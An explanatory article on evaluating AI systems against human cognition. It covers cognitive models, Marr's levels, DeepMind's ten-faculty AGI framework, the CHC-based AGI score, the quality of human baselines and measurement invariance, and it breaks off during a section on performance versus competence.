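# Cognitive models and human comparison in the evaluation of artificial intelligence

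## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system against human cognition?

Evaluating an AI system against human cognition means using what psychologists know about people to judge what the system can do or how it does it. The evidence may simply be human scores on the same test, or it may be an experiment designed to expose a particular habit of thought or a mathematical model of how people remember or choose. The idea goes back to the 1950s, but interest grew quickly after 2020, when general-purpose language models began to give sensible answers to questions written for human volunteers in experiments.

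A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical weights, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text only to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most developers then use examples of good answers and ratings of the model's replies to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, a phase called post-training. Nobody writes the rules of arithmetic or logic into the model, so researchers have to test it afterwards to find out how much of either it can do.

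Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model can do arithmetic. Arithmetic ability is the construct, the thing the test should measure, and nobody can observe it directly. The researcher picks a task that requires it, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers, writes a thousand problems and counts the share the model gets right. A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a fixed scoring rule that different teams can run on different systems. The share of correct answers is the model's performance, which is specific to the test and its conditions, such as the wording, the number of attempts and whether the model had room to work through the steps. Capability is what the model is able to do, and the researcher has to infer it from performance.

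A model's score can overstate or understate its ability. The model may reproduce answers to problems that appeared in its training text, or it may multiply well but lose marks because it wrote its answers in a format the scoring program did not expect. Psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance for this reason. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to machines, where a failure may come from the phrasing of the query or the method of evaluation rather than a lack of ability.

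### A simple cognitive model

A cognitive model is an account of the processes that produce behaviour, precise enough to predict responses. It may be a set of equations or a computer program, but the idea is easiest to see in school subtraction. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on the work of thousands of pupils and traced many of their wrong answers to "bugs", small and definite faults in the procedure a child follows. One child never borrows, and in every column takes the smaller digit from the larger. Faced with 81 − 38, that child writes 57. Another writes 0 in any column that calls for borrowing. A third adds the ten correctly but forgets to reduce the column to the left. The rules have different consequences for the same three problems:

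| Procedure | 59 − 23 | 81 − 38 | 62 − 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 43 | 18 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 36 | 57 | 22 |
| Zero instead of borrowing | 36 | 50 | 20 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 36 | 53 | 28 |

All three children score one out of three, so a teacher cannot tell them apart from the score alone. A teacher who knows each child's bug can predict the digits that child will write on the next test. Brown and VanLehn attributed a bug to a child only if it generated the child's answers to an entire test, which makes it very unlikely that the pattern is due to chance.

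Brown and VanLehn also wanted to explain why children have these bugs and not others. They proposed that a child with an incomplete procedure reaches an impasse, such as having to borrow from a zero, and improvises a repair to carry on. A good theory should generate every bug that teachers observe and none of the absurd ones they never see. Brown and VanLehn admitted that theirs fell short, mainly in the part that generates the incomplete procedures.

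### What is computed, how, and in what

The subtraction example shows the difference between getting the right answer and the method used to get it. The best-known statement of this distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982). He held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explanations at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

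Marr called the most abstract level of explanation computational theory. It covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together, conditions like these define addition. The middle level covers the procedure, including how the numbers are represented and the steps for transforming them. For instance, the register might represent numbers as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The lowest level is the hardware. Marr pointed out that a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register, although the two are physically very different.

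The levels constrain one another only loosely. Two devices can compute the same function by different procedures, so a person and a language model that both multiply correctly match at the top level but may differ at all the others. Most test scores provide evidence only about the top level.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, predicting the next token, because it is the one thing about these systems that people specified exactly. At the level of procedure, they recommend psychologists' indirect methods, such as studying patterns of error or asking for similarity judgements. At the hardware level, researchers study artificial neurons and the circuits they form. They have an advantage over neuroscientists if they can access the network's weights, but outsiders lack that access for many leading commercial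 systems.

### Three practices

Researchers who compare AI systems with people may be doing any of three things, and published claims often slide from one to another.

The simplest way to evaluate an AI system against human cognition is to give the same tasks to the system and to a defined sample of people, whose scores form a human baseline. If a model answers more exam questions correctly than a group of graduates, the result shows how their scores compare, but not how the model or the graduates reached their answers.

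A more ambitious practice is to use a psychological model as a measuring instrument. A researcher could give a language model the subtraction test and look for a bug that reproduces its wrong digits, or fit an equation for human choice to the machine's choices and use the best-fitting values to describe the machine. This assumes that an instrument made for people still measures something in a machine, and researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for people can lead researchers to credit a machine with too much or too little, and recommend methods that animal behaviour researchers developed to deal with the same risk. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further, arguing that because psychological tests are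 calibrated on human populations, a machine's high score is not by itself evidence of the human trait.

While both of these practices study the AI system itself, a third treats the system as a model of the human mind in order to learn about people. According to *CogGym* (2026), a project for large-scale comparison of human and machine cognition, similarities in behaviour have led researchers to treat the most advanced models as computational hypotheses about human thought. A prominent attempt at such a model is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments.

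Evaluating an AI system against human cognition calls for a higher standard of evidence. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) requires researchers to consider explanations in which the result reflects no human process. One such explanation is nearly always available for a language model. Its training text includes the tests and descriptions of how people answer them, so it can reproduce a human bias because psychologists wrote about it.

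The significance of a result depends on why researchers are comparing a model with people. People are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, although validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. Ku and colleagues report that language models show the same bias. When models are scored against a human baseline, the bias lowers their scores on some items, much as it lowers people's. Researchers who use the experiment to study the model learn that its judgments of validity depend partly on subject matter. The result is so far only weak evidence about the human mind, because the model may have learned the bias from text that biased people wrote.

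### From the Logic Theorist to GPT-3

The third practice is the oldest. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, proposed that a computer program can be a theory of how a person solves problems. A program fixes every step, so anyone can run it and see what behaviour the theory predicts. Their example, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it the first 52 theorems from a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and let it use the theorems it had proved in later proofs. It proved 38. They then cleared the proved theorems from its memory and gave it one of the later ones alone. The program failed to prove it, though it had earlier done so in about ten seconds. When they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People's success also depends on hints and on the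 order of problems, and Newell and colleagues took this resemblance as evidence for their theory.

They also made the program print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, including those that failed. A researcher can compare this trace with what a person says while thinking aloud about the same problem, and so compare their steps as well as their answers. In 1958 the comparison was only qualitative because the human data were qualitative. Newell and Simon pursued it in later work.

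Newell and colleagues knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. They replied that nobody had specified another mechanism that could do the same thing, apart from an exhaustive search that would need hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs the Logic Theorist found in minutes. That reply was fair then, but it is weak now that language models prove theorems without anyone having designed them to reason as people do.

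By 1990 Newell worried that psychology had split into small, separate theories of memory, attention and so on. He argued for cognitive architectures, single systems that would account for how all the parts work together. ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the most successful. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes its specialised modules for vision, hand movement, memory and current goals. Each module places a small amount of information in a buffer. A central collection of if-then rules responds only to what is in the buffers, and one rule fires at a time, in a cycle of about 50 milliseconds.

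Because the ACT-R architecture includes timings, it predicts response times as well as answers. In one experiment, people practised two simple tasks, naming the pitch of a tone (445 milliseconds on average) and pressing a key to show where something appeared (279 milliseconds). When they did both at once, the times rose only slightly, to 456 and 283 milliseconds. An ACT-R model reproduces this near-perfect overlap. Its explanation is that people detect a position sooner than a tone, so the two tasks need the central rules at different moments.

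The most visible use of psychologists' methods to study language models was by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022; published in a journal in 2023) treated GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a participant in a series of classic experiments. On the first twelve short written problems, GPT-3 answered six correctly, and all twelve answers counted as human-like, meaning either correct or wrong in the way people commonly are. That criterion is generous, and Binz and Schulz did not rely on it much. Many of the problems are famous, so GPT-3's training data probably included them or close copies, a difficulty that researchers call contamination. Small changes to a problem could also change GPT-3's answer. One problem asks which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 chose correctly, which most people do not, but it chose wrongly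 when Binz and Schulz listed the cards in a different order.

Binz and Schulz therefore moved to tasks that a program could newly generate. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of six well-known human biases. GPT-3 did better than people at choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, averaging 2.72 points below the best option, compared with 3.24 for people. But people with several choices left deliberately try the option they know less about, and Binz and Schulz found no sign that GPT-3 did this. GPT-3 did worse on a test of causal reasoning, where it made the same predictions for two causal structures under which adding a substance by hand should have different effects.

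The specific results are now out of date. Ku and colleagues report that later models that write out their reasoning before answering choose between gambles almost entirely rationally. The approach has lasted better, especially the practice of altering a familiar problem to see whether the model still succeeds.

### The limits of a single score

Benchmarks gave the field shared measures that made its progress easier to track. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that a benchmark score shows how a system performs under stated conditions, not how it behaves under ambiguity, social pressure or a long conversation. This limitation matters more for an assistant that advises and persuades people than for a program with one narrow job.

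A score can mislead even about the task it measures. In the task with two unknown payoffs, GPT-3 had a better average than people but lacked a strategy that they use, which the average alone would have hidden. Scores can also hide systematic failures. A group led by Thomas McCoy reasoned from the training objective that a language model should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues describe the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. An average over the two kinds of list would not reflect the accuracy on either, and would not show which counts to check by hand.

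## How is an AI system placed on a scale of human performance?

To get around the limits of a single score, researchers can score each ability separately and report where the system ranks among people on each one. A reader could then see that a system remembers more than most adults but plans worse than most. Researchers must choose the abilities, the tests for each one, and the group of people who take the same tests, and the system's reported position depends heavily on these choices.

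### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a detailed plan of this kind in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, offer it as a way to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

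| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sights, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters for the task |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
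| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

The first eight are building blocks, while problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the others at once.

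Burnell and colleagues chose the faculties from decades of research on people, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. They divide each faculty into narrower abilities. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to do something when the occasion arises, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, and discarding outdated information. Some faculties are hard to test separately, most clearly learning and memory. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction has failed at learning, whereas one that takes in the correction but later loses it has failed at memory.

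The list covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, which puts it at the top of Marr's three levels. Burnell and colleagues therefore avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, because that division describes mechanisms in the human brain that a machine may not have. They also leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they want researchers to measure it alongside everything else. They present the list as a starting point. The claim that these ten faculties capture what general intelligence requires is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each one affects practical work.

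### From test scores to a profile

Burnell and colleagues' procedure begins by testing the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in format and include some that are easy for people and hard for machines. They should also be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

The next step is to give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a high-school diploma in the United States. They want a broad sample because human ability varies widely. They limit it to adults with this education because they want the comparison to be relevant to real work, which uses knowledge and skills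 that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education. Including adults who left school earlier would probably raise a system's position on tests that reward schooling, and sampling only university graduates would probably lower it.

The last step is to draw a cognitive profile, a chart of the system's position in each faculty. The position is a percentile, the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Percentiles account for a test's difficulty, since 70% correct could beat nearly everyone on a hard test and almost nobody on an easy one. But they can magnify small differences where many people have similar scores. On a 100-question test where people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, a system that scores 70 is at the 50th percentile. If it gets three more questions right on a second run, it moves to the 62nd.

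According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median in one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations, while one above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each and will probably do well in many. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. Under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would outperform only one person in eleven in all ten.

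Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, which could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring it to beat the best person tested, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

### How many people are enough

The people tested are a sample, so a percentile has a margin of error. Suppose researchers test 100 randomly chosen adults and the system outperforms 50 of them. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or five percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The system's true position among all such adults could plausibly be anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile. Quadrupling the sample to 400 halves the margin to about five points, and a margin of two points takes about 2,500 people.

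Using ten faculties makes this worse. A system whose true position is the 55th percentile in all ten has about a 13% chance of falling below the median of a 100-person sample in any given faculty. If researchers drew a new sample for each faculty, the system would fall below the median in at least one about three times out of four, and they would wrongly conclude that it had a significant weakness. Using the same people throughout would lower that figure but not eliminate the risk.

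Placing a system near the top of the scale requires even larger samples. If a system beats all 100 people in a sample, researchers can be 95% confident only that it is above the 97th percentile. To show with the same confidence that it is above the 99th, it would have to beat everyone in a sample of about 300.

Burnell and colleagues insist that researchers report uncertainty, which they say comes mainly from the quality of the tasks, how well the tasks isolate the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's answers. The human sample adds a further margin of error.

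### What the Kaggle competition produced

Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good benchmarks for other faculties are public, which exposes them to contamination. Google DeepMind therefore ran a competition with Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design tests for the four faculties with large gaps and for executive functions, and could try them on leading AI models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and four grand prizes of $25,000.

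The results came out on 1 June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that another grand-prize winner was made by an AI, but gives no other evidence for this. The piece also recommends software products.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* gives a better account of Turn Bench, one winner in the executive functions track. It was written by zxsimon, one of the entry's two designers. Turn Bench consists of simple turn-based games whose conditions change midway. In the farming games, a player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and then the target changes. In one game, a small Claude model detected that its farm could no longer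 finish in time and described building it as a critical mistake, but kept building. The battle games have hidden rules about which creature beats which. Another model found an ideal match-up on its third turn, then spent its next turns rechecking worse ones until the rules reversed.

All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial. This suggests that the rules were not the obstacle for the models, but five testers are too few to establish a human percentile. zxsimon acknowledges other limits, including the lack of evidence that a model's score stays consistent across prompts or predicts its performance on practical tasks.

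Google has since started a second Kaggle project, which is less directly relevant to human percentiles. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) describes 544 elementary questions in text and images that test whether a model answers correctly every time, including on slight variations. The announcement gives no human scores, but it implicitly compares models with people because the questions come from everyday life and an ordinary adult should get them right.

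### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and the AGI score

Five months before the DeepMind framework appeared, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar list by a different method in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they regard as the best-supported model of human intelligence and which has shaped almost every major individually administered intelligence test since the late 1990s.

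The CHC theory grew out of factor analysis. When psychologists give many tests to many people, some scores are correlated. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to do well on general knowledge. Factor analysis finds clusters of correlated scores and treats each as the sign of an underlying ability. Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, combined two earlier schemes, one from Raymond Cattell and John Horn and the other from John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the result as three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom. McGrew's table lists 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory and smell.

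AI researchers had noticed the theory long before. *AI Evaluation* (2014) pointed out that the broad abilities in the theory roughly match the subfields of AI, such as reasoning, learning and perception.

Hendrycks and colleagues drop the physical abilities and arrange the rest into ten domains, each worth ten points. Within a domain they divide the points again, so that general knowledge gives two each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A score of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

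| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now well behind the best systems, but the pattern in their scores is still informative. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new information from its experience, which people do constantly.

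Both lists have ten entries, but they overlap only partly. Three of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) are essentially school subjects, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge as part of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a domain and include planning and the understanding of other people's minds under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues put planning under executive functions and make social cognition a separate faculty.

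Hendrycks and colleagues specify a list of tasks and set the standard at what a well-educated adult can do. Anyone can check the tasks by hand with the best tests available at the time, so outdated tests are easy to replace. A score of 57% is therefore a share of a checklist, not a percentile or "57% of a human". Burnell and colleagues mainly criticize existing measures, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people and not covering the whole of human cognition.

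The total depends on how one divides abilities into categories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of competing definitions of AGI, separates the CHC theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the later decisions about adapting and weighting the tests. Those decisions are discretionary, and the theory's long record with people does not validate them. Three of the ten domains in the table concern memory. Merging them into one, as the DeepMind list does, and weighting all eight resulting domains equally raises GPT-5 from 57% to 65% and GPT-4 from 27% to 29%. Adding up points also lets a high score in one domain offset a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both models a total of zero, because each scores zero in at least one domain.

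The theory relies on factor analysis, which works on differences between people and so cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Machines may fail at exactly these abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding questions such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. It is also an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people, a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance.

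### What makes a human baseline good or bad

The DeepMind procedure works only if the human scores are sound, and most published baselines come from much smaller efforts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers who use a human baseline state how many people took part, how they recruited them and what qualifications they had. Developers should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why.

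A comparison with human performance depends on which people were recruited. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive capabilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers. This allows a comparison between groups, but the average age of the oldest group was under 28, so the 36 people don't represent adults in general. To measure how long various problems take people, *Think Fast* (2026) recruited participants through the researchers' professional networks. It collected 733 attempts but could not determine how many different people made them, because its two sets of records had no identifier in common. The number of people matters because ten attempts from one person carry less information about people in general than one attempt from each of ten people.

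Participants who are bored or poorly motivated lower the human baseline, which makes the AI system look better by comparison. For *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe series of measurements over time, university students volunteered without pay. AwarenessBench participants received $70 if their submissions passed quality checks, which gave them a reason to avoid careless work, though not necessarily to do their best. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which uses games that mix cooperation and competition, aimed to recruit 50 adults, each paid by the hour to play every game. An hourly rate compensates people fairly for their time but doesn't reward them for playing well, whereas a bonus for correct answers would give them a reason to try harder.

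Time limits have a similar effect. A person with one minute per question may fail problems they would solve in ten, so a baseline from a rushed test reflects speed as much as ability. The baseline also depends on how researchers handle failed attempts. *Think Fast* took its human times only from correct attempts, about two-thirds of the total. This is reasonable for estimating how long a solution takes, but it leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so the times describe only people who can do the task.

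Giving people and models the same instructions is difficult because developers rewrite prompts until a model does well, while people usually see one version of the instructions once. zxsimon suggests thinking of any model's score as its capability multiplied by how well the prompt draws it out. Clear instructions, practice questions and motivation draw out people's ability in the same way. A fair comparison gives both sides comparable help, even when the wording differs.

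Researchers have looked more closely at how papers report human judgements of machine-written text than at human baselines. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025 for 20 details that a reader would want. The median paper reported seven. Only 29% mentioned pay, 23% left out the number of human judges, and none had calculated in advance how large a sample it needed. These figures are indirect evidence about baselines, which use people as competitors rather than judges, but they suggest that many AI researchers have not picked up the routines that psychologists use when they test people. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, includes the adequacy of the human comparison among the things a reader needs to interpret a claim about capability.

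### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench's comparison of models with people depends on a small human sample. Its multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks are designed to be easy for people and hard for language models. An early version of its website, titled *Simple Bench*, stated that English speakers could score 90% or more while leading models got less than half. When the developers tested people, the average score was 83.7%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and each model's score is its average over five runs. The human average is provisional and comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions.

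When the best models scored around 40% on SimpleBench, the size of the human sample hardly mattered, because no plausible error in the baseline could have closed a gap of more than 40 points. In a November 2025 copy of the leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the models with 76.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a third-party note that its publisher labels unverified, lists a newer version, Fable 5.1, at 86.6% in September 2026. By November the SimpleBench website had crossed out its claim that people outperform every model.

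A sample of nine people is too small to show when that happened. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess but not an extreme one, the 95% margin on the average is nearly eight points either way. The true average could then be anywhere from about 76% to 91%, and all three model scores fall inside that range. Leading models may have passed the average person in late 2025, or may still not have by September 2026. The sample is also too small to place a model precisely on a percentile scale, since each person accounts for 11 percentile points.

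### The model or the whole system

Giving people and machines the same conditions is harder when an AI system is more than a language model. Companies deploy models with standing instructions, web search, the ability to run programs and sometimes access to other AI systems. Developers call the software around the model a harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Outsiders often cannot separate the parts because companies do not disclose how they fit together. Results for a bare model are also a poor guide to the performance of the product that people use.

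Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that when a system is tested with tools, the ability researchers credit to the model depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical dates on the internet, a test of memory for history measures its skill at searching instead. At a minimum, they require that the people in the baseline have the same tools as the system, but they leave the choice of tools to be decided for each test.

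The purpose of the comparison can settle much of the question of which tools to allow. An employer who wants to know whether a system can prepare a market report should compare the system, with its tools, to an analyst who has a computer and a search engine. A psychologist studying memory should take the tools away from both. Even then, the conditions may not match. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering has the equivalent of ample scrap paper, and it can refer back to the question throughout. A person doing long multiplication without a pencil has to remember every intermediate digit. If researchers allow notes on only one side, the notes account for part of the gap they find.

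## When does a test made for people measure the same thing in a machine?

The same test can measure different abilities in a person and a machine, even when both have the same instructions and tools. Designers of tests for people assume that test-takers understand the questions, try to answer them, and haven't seen the answers. They also assume that people who answer correctly did so mostly by using the ability being tested, and that these people have the ordinary skills that go with it. Designers seldom state these assumptions because they hold for most adults most of the time, but any of them can fail for a language model.

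### Equal ability, equal chance

Psychologists already faced a version of this problem when they gave one test to people from different countries or language groups. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with θ standing for ability:

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

Invariance allows groups to differ in average ability, and so in average score. It only rules out a difference in average score between equally able members of the two groups.

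A child who has never watched cricket may fail an arithmetic question about cricket scores that an equally good arithmetician who plays every weekend gets right. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) looked for it in a student exam by comparing how groups of students did on each question, after allowing for ability. It flagged questions where the gap exceeded 0.6 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). A gap of 0.6 is the difference between a 50% chance of success and a chance of about 65%.

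Checking for questions that favour one group can miss bias when the groups are people and machines. Researchers usually estimate a test-taker's ability from the rest of the test, so they can only find questions that favour one group more than the other questions do. If the whole test appeared in a model's training text, every question may favour the model to a similar degree, and none will stand out.

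For questionnaires, researchers often write the idea as an equation. The score on item *i* is

x*ᵢ* = τ*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*θ + ε*ᵢ*

where θ is the trait, λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the item reflects it, τ*ᵢ* is the item's starting level and ε*ᵢ* is noise. Full invariance requires all the item's properties to be the same for both groups, while a weaker form requires only the λ values to match. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* treats invariance as something researchers must test before they read a model's score as equivalent to a person's, and gives a personality test as an example that fails.

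*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports problems with giving the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire for five broad personality traits, to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers did not cluster into the five traits as people's do. The usual fit statistics were far below acceptable levels even where the items looked consistent with one another, which is often the first thing a researcher checks.

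Ability tests have similar problems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, point out that psychologists treat fast processing as a sign of intelligence in people. Smaller language models usually run faster than larger ones, but their speed is not a sign of greater intelligence. Machine abilities may also divide up differently from human ones. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three underlying factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. McGrew's table for people lists 16 broad abilities, although 27 tasks could hardly have revealed that many.

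Language models often rank questions from easy to hard somewhat as people do, but get the actual difficulty levels wrong, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026). On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. In another example, the typical error was 1.90 on a scale from −2 to 2. If the difficulties were evenly spread, guessing zero for every question would have given a typical error of about 1.15.

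### Why passing the bar exam means more for a person

An exam usually tests a sample of what an employer or a university cares about. The bar exam, for example, covers only part of a lawyer's work. It is still a useful filter for people, because those who can pass it have nearly always picked up other skills on the way, such as remembering a client's story from one meeting to the next, noticing when the client leaves something out, and recognising when a question is beyond them. The examiners don't need to test these skills separately.

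A model can learn to pass the exam from text, without the years of life and study that would give a person other skills as well. The model may have those skills too, but passing the exam is much weaker evidence of them than it would be for a person. In the profile described in the previous section, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new information, a combination that would suggest severe amnesia in a person.

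A test can be excellent for people without being valid for a new kind of test-taker. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of university entrance tests. Universities rely on them because they expect a good score to reflect subject knowledge, problem-solving ability and work ethic, and expect these qualities to predict success in a degree. We can learn little about a model's work ethic from its score. Burden also imagines giving a written intelligence test to a dog. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs have some intelligence.

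### Performance and competence

The dog's performance fell short of its competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines rarely consider this possibility, although psychologists who study infants and animals constantly have to.

Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists therefore use puppet shows in which an object sometimes floats without support. Babies stare longer when the object floats, as if surprised, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

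A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. That is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

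Firestone applied the same reasoning to neural networks that label photographs, and recommended three kinds of adjustment. One is to give the machine human limitations. Changes too faint for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a cat as a dog, and many researchers took this as proof that networks see quite differently from us. When one group required the changes to work through a simulated human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people as well, at least when they saw the pictures briefly.

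Researchers can also place people under the machine's limitations. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". These answers seem less absurd given that a network can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a short list of labels, people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

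Sometimes it is better to give people and machines different tasks. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but they abruptly fail when the patch is smaller than a critical size. Networks seemed to decline gradually when tested on patches taken from experiments on people. When Christina Funke's group selected patches to suit the network, the network showed the same abrupt drop.

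Firestone thought one difference remained after all these adjustments. Nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched but performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The researchers attributed this failure to the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) then reported that, contrary to earlier suggestions, feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. A failure that persists under fair testing is good evidence about the networks tested, but much weaker evidence about what networks of that kind can ever do.

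### Success without the ability

Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student cheats. A model can do this in more ways than a student can, and none requires intent. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. BERT, then one of the best language models, was right 84% of the time on the standard test.

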